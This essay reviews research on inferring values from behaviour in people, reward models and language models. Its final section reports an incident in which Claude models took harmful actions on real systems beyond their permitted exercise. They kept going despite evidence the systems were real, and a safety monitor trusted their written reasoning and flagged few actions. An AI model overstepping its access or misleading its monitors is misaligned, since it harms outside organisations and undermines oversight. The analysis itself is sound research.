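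A third reader put Armstrong's questions to two versions of GPT-3. The version that OpenAI had tuned on human feedback gave the same sensible answers, but the original gave a huge range of creative but mostly useless ones. An untuned model continues text rather than answering questions, so the original may have absorbed the same assumptions without its answers showing them. But anyone who uses a tuned model as an interpreter gets the assumptions that the tuning brings out. The reader noted that OpenAI had not explained how it did the tuning, and could have used different people with different instructions.

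### How well models infer what people want

*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled test of five models from that year. The test was adapted from an experiment by Jern and colleagues, in which people ranked 47 choices between sets of sweets. The chooser always got a particular sweet, X, and participants ranked the choices by how strongly each one suggested that the chooser liked X. For example, taking X instead of two other sweets suggests a stronger liking than taking X when nothing else is available.

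When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking and at 0.95 with the ranking from a formula that assumes choosers are noisily rational. The smallest model's ranking correlated at 0.66 with people's. When electric shocks replaced the sweets, people's inferences matched the formula less closely, and GPT-4o's inferences correlated more strongly with people's (0.87) than with the formula's (0.68).

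Armstrong therefore seems to have been right that language models pick up the assumptions people make about each other, but these assumptions are too charitable. Liu and colleagues also asked the models to predict nearly 10,000 of real people's choices between gambles. The rule "pick the gamble with the higher expected value" had a correlation of only 0.48 with people's choices, but 0.94 with GPT-4o's predictions. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, its answers were less rational and closer to what the people had chosen.

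An interpreter who assumes people are this rational is likely to make the mistake Thagard and Nisbett warned about, of attributing an unusual taste to somebody who has merely miscalculated. Newer models may predict gamblers better, but in this study the more capable models generally predicted more rational behaviour.

The experiment with sweets compared the models' answers with other people's, so it could not show whether either was correct. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, instead asked the people being interpreted. Twenty people chatted with a friendly chatbot for about a month, sending 159 messages each on average, and rated 57 statements about what matters to them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). A language model then read each person's chats and filled in the same questionnaire for them.

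The model gave the person's exact rating 30.1 per cent of the time and came within one point 63.6 per cent of the time. Random answers would give the exact rating 17 per cent of the time and come within one point at most half the time, so the chats clearly helped, though not enormously. The model was also poor at telling some participants apart. On the value of developing one's own ideas, it came within one point 75 per cent of the time, but its agreement with participants was almost no better than chance (0.01, where 1 is perfect). Agreement was highest on humility, at 0.48.

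Some of its larger errors had recognisable causes:

| Statement | Model's rating | Participant's rating | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is important that the country is secure and stable | 2 | 5 | He had never brought it up |
| It is important to care for nature | 2 | 6 | The model saw no link with his interest in meditation |
| It is important to be wealthy | 2 | 5 | The model cited a cheap kebab eaten for lunch |
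| It is important that nobody should ever shame her | 6 | 3 | She had joked about being embarrassed to exist |
| It is important to have the power to make people do what he wants | 5 | 2 | He had enjoyed "psychoanalysing" the chatbot |

The participants' ratings are not a perfect standard either. Some had misread questions, and a Korean participant thought Koreans tend to choose answers near the middle. Another participant rated caring for nature at 5 and the model rated it at 2, but she thought the low score was fair because she did little to protect nature. Her stated preference differed from her revealed one, and the model's rating reflected what she did. When participants compared unlabelled charts of the two sets of ratings, a quarter thought the model's chart represented them better.

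The model tended to overrate self-direction and underrate tradition. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) cites research finding that language models often rank self-direction and concern for everyone's welfare above power and tradition in their own answers. The model may therefore have attributed its own priorities to the participants. But the participants, who were mostly young, may have had little reason to mention tradition to a friendly chatbot. To separate these explanations, researchers could give the same chats to models that express different values and compare the ratings.

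A language model's assumptions are hard to check more directly. With a model like Baker's, a researcher can change what a walker supposedly believes and see how the predictions change. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) points out that a language model can predict in words where an agent will go, but provides no separate belief or desire for a researcher to alter. Adding one would take substantial engineering. The explanations that Yun and colleagues' model wrote for its ratings may therefore not describe how it arrived at those ratings.

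### Inferring values from other values

The man who never mentioned his country's security is an example of what de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls the value generalisation problem. People care about far more things than they have occasion to show. De Font-Reaulx does not want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to run away from one. He is also confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want one, because he can infer this from other things the cousin presumably values, such as staying healthy.

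His solution is to infer values from other values as well as from behaviour. He gives this formula for the value of an outcome o:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Here r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. Impact(o, x) is how much o improves or worsens the person's prospects regarding another outcome x, according to the person's own beliefs. De Font-Reaulx's example is Miriam, who wants to avoid the flu. Suppose that having flu is worth −10 to her, and that she believes a vaccine would cut her risk from 30 to 10 per cent. Being vaccinated is then worth (0.1 × −10) − (0.3 × −10) = 2 to her, even if she doesn't value vaccination for its own sake. From her choice to get the vaccine, an ordinary inverse reinforcement learning algorithm might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. It would then have no basis for predicting that she will avoid flu in other ways.

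De Font-Reaulx argues that this structure makes even unprecedented catastrophes easy to judge, since they would destroy so much that people already care about. In Yun and colleagues' study, the model reached one correct rating in a similar way. The participant had never discussed national security, but the model inferred his concern for it from his interest in strategy games, AI risk and law school.

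The method interprets people's reasoning charitably, because it assumes that they value whatever they believe will get them what they want. De Font-Reaulx calls this the instrumental rationality assumption and cites evidence from neuroscience that the brain calculates expected value. That evidence supports the assumption as a general rule, but people often fail to want the means to their ends. The method also requires knowing what the person believes. If Miriam thought vaccines caused flu, the same value would lead her to avoid them.

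It needs less charity about desires, since an interpreter who knows a few basic values can work out many others. But she still has to find the basic ones. In our transfusion example, living scores 1 and a transfusion raises the man's chance of survival from 5 to 95 per cent, so the formula gives

V(transfusion) = r(transfusion) + 0.9

If the interpreter assumes that the Witness has no feelings about blood as such, r is 0 and he should want the transfusion, so she will look for a mistake to explain his refusal. If taking blood is worth −10 to him, his refusal makes sense. De Font-Reaulx could answer that the −10 comes from a deeper wish to obey God and a belief about what God forbids. That would explain why a Witness might accept red cells after the rule changed. But the interpreter would first have to know that he put obedience above his life, which is what she was trying to find out.

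De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a machine should do about values that rest on false beliefs. He imagines someone who likes smoking only because he wrongly thinks it is almost harmless. The formula gives smoking one value based on his beliefs and another based on the facts, and the designers would have to decide which one the machine should act on.

### The same preferences, interpreted by different models

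A reward model is also an interpreter, because it infers what people value from their choices between answers. Developers usually build it from an existing language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked whether the choice of starting model matters.

One study recorded how highly ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma, scored different words as answers to 54 variations on questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual goals, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". On average, the ten highest-scoring words for the Gemma models included five about relationships and none about individual goals, while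 those for the Llama models included 3.7 about relationships and 2.3 about individual goals.

Developers had trained these reward models in various ways, so Christian and colleagues trained their own pair, one from Llama and one from Gemma, with identical settings and the same 77,000 preferences. The gap between them narrowed at first but stopped closing about a third of the way through training. In further experiments, roughly 100,000 preferences were needed to reduce the difference substantially, and even that many did not close the gap between either model and one built on Alibaba's Qwen. The researchers found the same difference between Llama and Gemma before any tuning, so it must have come from the original training on text. The difference was generally greater in larger models.

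This resembles our test for smuggled values, because changing the interpreter changed the inferred values even though the evidence and method stayed the same. In the formula for Baker's observer, the starting model supplies P(R), the observer's estimate of what people value before it sees any choices. Preferences about everyday answers contain little information about what the greatest thing in the world is, so the starting model has a large effect.

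The difference may not be entirely one of values, since the two starting models may have learned different facts about what people say. One-word answers are also a crude measure, because a model that scores "love" above "freedom" may still sensibly score advice for a patient who refuses a blood transfusion. But a developer who chooses Llama for its speed or price may also be choosing how the finished system interprets people.

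### Whose judgements enter the training

The programmers' ethics can enter Armstrong's clickbait detector at two further points. They judge what readers really want when they choose the example headlines. Armstrong points out that they do so again when they adjust the program until its classifications look right, although this may feel like debugging. Suppose a woman clicks on every story about a film star's divorce. She may enjoy the gossip or regret every click, and a programmer who looks down on gossip will be quicker to conclude that she regrets clicking.

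Chatbot developers make similar judgements on a larger scale when they decide who will rate the answers, since different raters may want different things. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged in 2022 that, in training GPT-3 to follow instructions, they had matched it to the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)".

Researchers also decide what to tell the raters. Dung's *Values in science and AI alignment research* discusses a 2022 paper in which Anthropic's researchers trained an assistant to be helpful and harmless. They deliberately left both words undefined and let the raters interpret them. This avoided imposing a definition, but it put the raters' own ideas of harm into the data.

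Finally, developers decide what counts as success. Dung argues that calling a system aligned partly means judging its behaviour to be desirable. For example, somebody who thinks people underrate how helpful long, careful answers are, because they take effort to read, could look at the same results as the developers and conclude that the training had worked less well. Developers could avoid this dispute by claiming only that their method works on a stated definition of helpfulness, but Dung finds that they rarely do. None of the experimental studies he discusses describes any of its assumptions as ethical in its abstract.

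In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 about aligning AI with human values. Of these, 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 91 per cent did not specify which group's values they referred to. Only 29 papers gave the number of raters, which was usually below 100.

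The figure for preferences may be too high for the field as a whole, because Smart and colleagues chose their sample from papers that cited four well-known papers, including *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Some classifications were also debatable. Two of the researchers read each paper, and they agreed about 75 per cent of the time on whether it defined value.

An engineer may not need to define values to improve how a system learns from ratings, since the method could work whoever does the rating. But if she claims that the system shares human values, readers need to know whose values she means and how she would recognise them.

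### Alternatives to preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target for alignment. People form preferences from reasons and values, revise those preferences, and may have no common scale for weighing some values against others. The paper proposes that each AI system follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system negotiate those standards.

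A system advising our surgeon might follow the standard from *Re MB*, that a competent patient may refuse treatment for any reason or none. It would not have to judge whether obeying God is a good reason, but it would still have to interpret the man to help the surgeon judge whether he is competent or too frightened to think. Somebody would also have to decide who negotiates the standard, since Jehovah's Witnesses, former members and doctors might all want different ones.

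When a machine must still learn from behaviour, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. This assumption would rule out the interpretation that a mouse hates cheese but always fails to avoid it. It is still a form of charity about reasoning, but it is more realistic than assuming perfect rationality. Like Grandy's principle of humanity, it leads us to expect understandable mistakes.

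Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that preferences mix values with addictions, fads and social pressure. Economists can exclude choices that people make while addicted or badly informed, but they must first decide what counts as addiction or enough information. Questionnaires have a similar problem because nobody can ask about every possible comparison, so whoever picks the questions must assume something about what is worth caring about. Written principles can be too vague. A chatbot told only to "be helpful" cannot work out from that whether to give a student the answers to a take-home exam.

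Proponents of "thick models of value" say these models specify what form a value takes and how it relates to other values, but not which values people should have. They compare the models to a grammar, which limits how we build sentences but not what we say. For example, Klingefjord and colleagues had a language model interview people about how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. They wanted to get past slogans such as "pro-life" and "pro-choice" and learn what people would pay attention to when choosing a reply, such as whether it was kind or supportive. They count these criteria as values only if people do not use them merely as a means to something else.

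Such a grammar can affect the content. Edelman and colleagues would leave out acquiring wealth because it is only a means, but Yun and colleagues' questionnaire treats wanting to be wealthy as a value, and the participant who had eaten the cheap kebab rated that value 5 out of 6. Edelman and colleagues also list "follow Biblical teachings" among the ideological statements that an interviewer should look for a deeper value behind. For the man refusing blood, following the Bible may be the whole reason, and an interviewer who kept looking might record a value that a secular reader finds easier to accept. Edelman and colleagues could reply that obedience would count if he considered it part of living well, but the interviewer would then have to decide when to stop asking and believe him.

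Both proposals still depend on ethical judgements, but they put more of those judgements in writing, where people can dispute them. This is better than leaving assumptions hidden in a language model, provided that the people it interprets can judge its explanations for themselves. When Yun and colleagues showed the man who cared about his country's security why the model had rated him 2, he replied, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." He may have learned something about himself, or he may have given up a value he held because the explanation was fluent. Yun and colleagues recommend showing people how uncertain the model is and which messages it relied on, so that they can challenge its conclusions.

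## Reading the values of language models from what they do

An interpreter of a language model can't start by assuming that it shares common human values, the way a surgeon can assume that a patient dislikes pain because nearly everyone does. Grandy's principle of humanity is little help, since the interpreter can hardly imagine herself in the model's position. The model also learned to write from people's writing, so if it writes "I care about honesty", that may show only that people often write such things.

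The interpreter can record everything that happens inside the model and run it again from the same point with one detail changed. Lewis imagined having this much information about Karl, but nobody has ever had it about a person.

### Attitudes inside the computation

Davidson's interpreter works from behaviour and Lewis's from all the physical facts. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) proposes starting from the computational facts about an AI system. For a neural network, these include its weights (the numbers that training sets), its activations (the numbers that change as it processes text), its inputs and outputs, and its history. An interpreter would use these and relevant facts about the system's surroundings to work out what the system believes and wants.

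Interpreting a system takes more than finding out which concepts are active. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing killing humans or not killing them. If it represents a war, it may believe that one has started or have the goal of starting one. Chalmers would like researchers to build a "thought log" that records such attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, 80 per cent confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move.

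Researchers can already do something like this for simple beliefs. They trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello and could then read the position of the pieces from its activations. When they changed the activations to represent a white piece instead of a black one, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. The researchers could check their readings against the real board, but Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend the method to goals without independent information about what the goals are. The method in *Supervised Reward Inference* also required such information.

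Chalmers requires very little charity. He expects any system with beliefs and desires to tend to act in ways it believes will satisfy its desires, because he thinks this is part of what beliefs and desires are. He doesn't assume that its desires are reasonable, and he warns that other principles of human psychology may not apply to it. He accepts that even a thermostat has goals in a loose sense.

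A principle this weak cannot rule out that a chess program lost on purpose. A thought log could rule it out, but to build one, somebody would first have to decide which activations are goals and which are predictions.

### Whether a chatbot wants anything

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models represent the world, but leave open whether they have beliefs and desires. An interpretationist would say they do only if their behaviour is orderly enough to explain as the pursuit of goals.

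Coding agents are good candidates for having both. They divide a large job into steps, write and test code, and change their plans when something fails. But the user gives them their goal, a new session may start with no memory of the last, and their training and instructions can conflict. Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious problem, since slightly rewording a question can change a model's behaviour a lot.

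They suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation involves a separate agent, so the one playing chess wants to win and does not care about the poem another is writing. Or perhaps a single agent has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it does not believe.

Each reply makes the model more coherent but has a drawback. If we treat every conversation as a new agent, learning one agent's desires may not help us predict the next one's behaviour. If we attribute a single goal of pleasing people, we can no longer take the model's statements as sincere. We could also explain almost any answer as an attempt to please somebody, much as the critics of betting experiments could explain almost any bad bet as a desire for amusement. Goldstein and Levinstein call for more research on how stable models' behaviour is when the prompt changes.

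### Fitting a utility function to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the preferences of 23 language models were coherent enough to count as values. They assembled 500 descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They repeatedly showed a model two of these, asked which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B".

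They then gave each outcome an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², to allow for inconsistent answers. They chose the numbers that best fitted the model's choices according to this formula:

P(x over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)])

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference in utility into a probability. If the parrot has an average utility of 1 and property rights for AIs have an average utility of 0.2, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 79 per cent of the time.

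Larger models had more definite preferences and fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. For the largest models, less than 1 per cent of sampled sets of three outcomes produced a cycle, compared with 25 per cent for random choices. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models develop value systems as they grow, and reported cases in which models valued themselves above humans.

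Davidson's interpreter has to assume coherence, whereas this study measured it. But the questions may have created preferences as well as revealed them, because a model that must answer "A" or "B" has no option for indifference. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would look indifferent. The study also relied mainly on stated preferences, and a model may rank descriptions consistently without acting to bring about the outcomes they describe.

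### Making one outcome better

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object in *Incoherent Values?* that a utility function is easy to fit to a fixed set of choices, and that real values should also extend to new cases. If a model would rather have a local river become clean enough to swim in than receive a parrot, it should also prefer the river becoming clean enough to drink from over receiving the parrot.

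A later study took 100 outcomes from the earlier one and added three worse and three better versions of each. Models chose between each of the seven versions and 30 other outcomes, and were asked each question 20 times. A model passed if it never became less likely to choose an outcome as the outcome improved.

| Model | Passed without reasoning first | Passed with reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
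| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

The average across all 16 combinations of model and setting was 59.5 per cent. The largest GPT-5.4 model did worse than the mid-sized one, which is evidence against coherence simply growing with size.

The test is strict about small drops, since a fall from 50 to 48 per cent at a single step counts as a failure even if the model's choices otherwise follow the order. But a model that rejects all seven versions every time also passes. Opus 4.6's choices changed unusually little as the outcomes improved, which may explain part of its high score. Having written the different versions may also have helped it.

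The researchers had to decide what counted as an improvement. They left out categories such as films and jobs, which had no clear order from worse to better, and kept only outcomes whose seven versions GPT-5.5 reliably ranked as intended. An agent with unusual but consistent values could therefore fail by preferring what the researchers considered worse. But unusual values do not explain most of the failures. When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they agreed with the intended order 97.3 per cent of the time on average, so they were also inconsistent by their own standards.

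Models were least consistent about personal freedom and religion, and most consistent about life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing disagreements among the people whose writing they learned from. If so, an interpreter who looked for the single most coherent ranking would hide a real conflict.

### Allowing a model to answer "Depends"

The answers a model is allowed to give also affect whether its stated and revealed preferences agree. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of preference in 24 models, using 16 values such as truthfulness and privacy. It measured stated preferences by asking a model which of two values it put first, and revealed preferences by asking it to choose an action in 3,000 dilemmas that set these values against each other. The dilemmas were imaginary, so these choices may not show what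 the model would do when its actions had real effects.

When models had to choose one of two answers in both the stated-preference questions and the dilemmas, the correlation between their stated and revealed rankings varied widely. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, it was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" to the stated-preference questions. When models could give these answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

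The researchers left neutral answers out of the rankings. Suppose a model compares truthfulness with other values 100 times. It answers "Depends" 90 times and chooses truthfulness in 8 of the remaining 10, so truthfulness wins 80 per cent of the comparisons that count and looks like a high priority. If the same model had to choose in the other 90 and picked truthfulness in 36, truthfulness would win only 44 per cent overall and look like a middling priority.

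Mahajan and colleagues exclude neutral answers because these would produce too many ties to rank the values. This is reasonable if we need a ranking, but "Depends" may be the most accurate answer to whether truthfulness matters more than privacy. If a doctor gave that answer, it would not show that she had no values. Some models gave neutral answers to nearly every dilemma, so we can learn little about their values from a ranking based on the few remaining choices.

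The 16 values came from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI, so the study could rank values those companies had written about but could not reveal one that neither had mentioned.

The researchers also gave each model its own stated ranking as an instruction before the dilemmas. This rarely brought the model's choices closer to the ranking, and it moved the Claude models' choices further away. Perhaps the stated rankings had little to do with how the models chose, or a list of 16 priorities is hard to apply.

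### The reason a model gives and the reason that changes its choice

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked models to choose between two options and name the feature that mattered most. In one set of questions, the options were drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety, durability and adherence (how easily patients could keep taking them). Other sets concerned public policies and software. They tested four models, each with and without extended reasoning.

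They used the choices to estimate how much weight, β, each model gave to each feature:

ln[P(A) / P(B)] = β₀ + Σ β × d

Here d is how many steps better A is than B on that feature, and β₀ allows for a general tendency to choose A or B. Suppose β₀ is 0 and the weights are 2 for efficacy, 0.5 for adherence and 0.8 for safety. Drug A is one step better on efficacy and two steps better on adherence, but two steps worse on safety. The total is 2 + 1 − 1.6 = 1.4, so the model should choose A about 80 per cent of the time. Efficacy contributes most to that choice, so the researchers would expect the model to name it.

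The formula predicted 80.4 per cent of choices in new problems, but its most important feature matched the one the model named only 61 per cent of the time. In some of the mismatches, the top features were nearly tied. When one feature clearly contributed most, the model named a different one in only 11 per cent of cases.

To test which account was better, Freedman and Toni removed the information about one feature at a time in 314 mismatches. Removing the feature that the formula identified changed the choice in 59.2 per cent of cases, compared with 36 per cent for the feature the model had named. This is better evidence than a good fit alone, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and observed the effect. It gives some reason to trust an interpretation of a model's choices over the model's own explanation.

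But it does not show that the model values efficacy. The researchers had told the model to choose the drug that would most improve patients' health over five years, so a high weight on efficacy may reflect the model's belief about what improves health rather than a value of its own.

### Models that said they were in a simulation

In 2026, Anthropic had to separate what several Claude models believed from what they valued. It had told the models that they were in a simulated cybersecurity exercise with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they took harmful actions on real organisations' systems. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and, in its first account on 30 July, suggested that the models had believed the real systems were part of the simulation.

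In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The models may have been careful but mistaken. They may have been reckless and carried on despite suspecting the systems were real. Or they may have had bad aims, such as doing damage for its own sake.

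Actions alone cannot distinguish a mistaken agent from a reckless one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose finishing the exercise is worth 1 point to both agents, and each continues if it expects less than 1 point of harm. The mistaken but careful agent counts harm to a real system as 50 points, and the reckless agent counts it as 1.1.

| Evidence that the systems are real | Careful agent's expected harm | Reckless agent's expected harm |
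|---|---|---|
| At first | 1% × 50 = 0.5, continues | 50% × 1.1 = 0.55, continues |
| Strong hints | 80% × 50 = 40, stops | 80% × 1.1 = 0.88, continues |
| A plain statement | 100% × 50 = 50, stops | 100% × 1.1 = 1.1, stops |

Anthropic ran this kind of test by replaying an incident with altered evidence. Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, whose written reasoning repeatedly called its surroundings simulated. At one point in the replays, adding signs that the systems were real made the model write that they might be real about 88 per cent of the time, up from about 11 per cent. But it still acted outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of replays, much as before. When a message stated plainly that the model had reached the public internet, the model never continued by the original route, though in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

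This resembles the reckless agent, if what the model wrote reflected what it believed. If the hints changed its words but not its expectations, a careful agent could have behaved the same way. When the researchers asked whether its actions might affect real people or systems, it acknowledged that they might in 17 per cent of replays with the added signs and 10 per cent without them, a difference that could easily be chance. Its answers also depended on who it was told would read them. It acknowledged possible harm 27 per cent of the time when told it was writing a private note, and 13 per cent otherwise.

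Anthropic also thinks that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each piece of evidence in isolation, judged that 79 per cent of it came from real systems. In its reasoning during the incident, the model clearly identified only 1 per cent as real. Some of this difference may have been justified, because the original model had been told it was in a simulation and the copies saw the evidence without that context. But if the rest came from a drive to finish the task, that drive partly caused the model's belief, so an interpreter cannot first work out the belief and then use it to infer what the model valued.

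Momentum may also have contributed. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of replays if it came immediately before the model's next step, but in only 40 per cent if it came three steps earlier. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, this looks more like a fault in the planner than a feature of the reward function.

Researchers also looked inside the model, as Chalmers recommends. One tool translates activations into sentences. In 19 per cent of the steps where the model called its surroundings simulated, the tool's description suggested that they were real. But the tool can produce false descriptions, so Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not express.

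Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have had a different false belief, that it had permission. When asked, it said 89 per cent of the time that the company was real and 75 per cent of the time that it had permission. More evidence that the company was real only reduced how often it continued from 69 to 67 per cent of replays. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23 per cent, and most of the remaining cases involved only reading. The model was still careless, because it questioned its permission in only 1.5 per cent of replays.

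Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond their tasks or had tried to hide what they did. When an unreleased research model's assigned target had stopped working and the researchers let it quit without penalty, it quit in every replay. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times during the original incident. An agent that wanted to cause damage would have had little reason to give up, so this behaviour is good evidence against bad aims in those two models, and it does not depend on believing what they said.

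To call a model reckless, an interpreter also has to decide how much risk the task justified. Two people could agree on how likely the model thought harm was and how little that affected its actions, yet disagree about whether it was reckless. Here the task was only an exercise, so few people would defend the risk. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since a misunderstanding reflects better on its models than recklessness does. But it rejected that explanation, and has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, access to investigate.

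Newer models are harder to interpret because the researchers tested them in a simulation. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of the simulated runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only when they had correctly said that the environment was simulated, so their behaviour does not show how much they would care about harming a real system.

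Trusting what a model writes can also mislead an automated interpreter. Anthropic tested a language model that monitors other models for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions because it concluded from the written reasoning that everything was simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about 50 per cent. But in another case, the monitor recognised the research model's incident only because that model had written about the harm it was causing.
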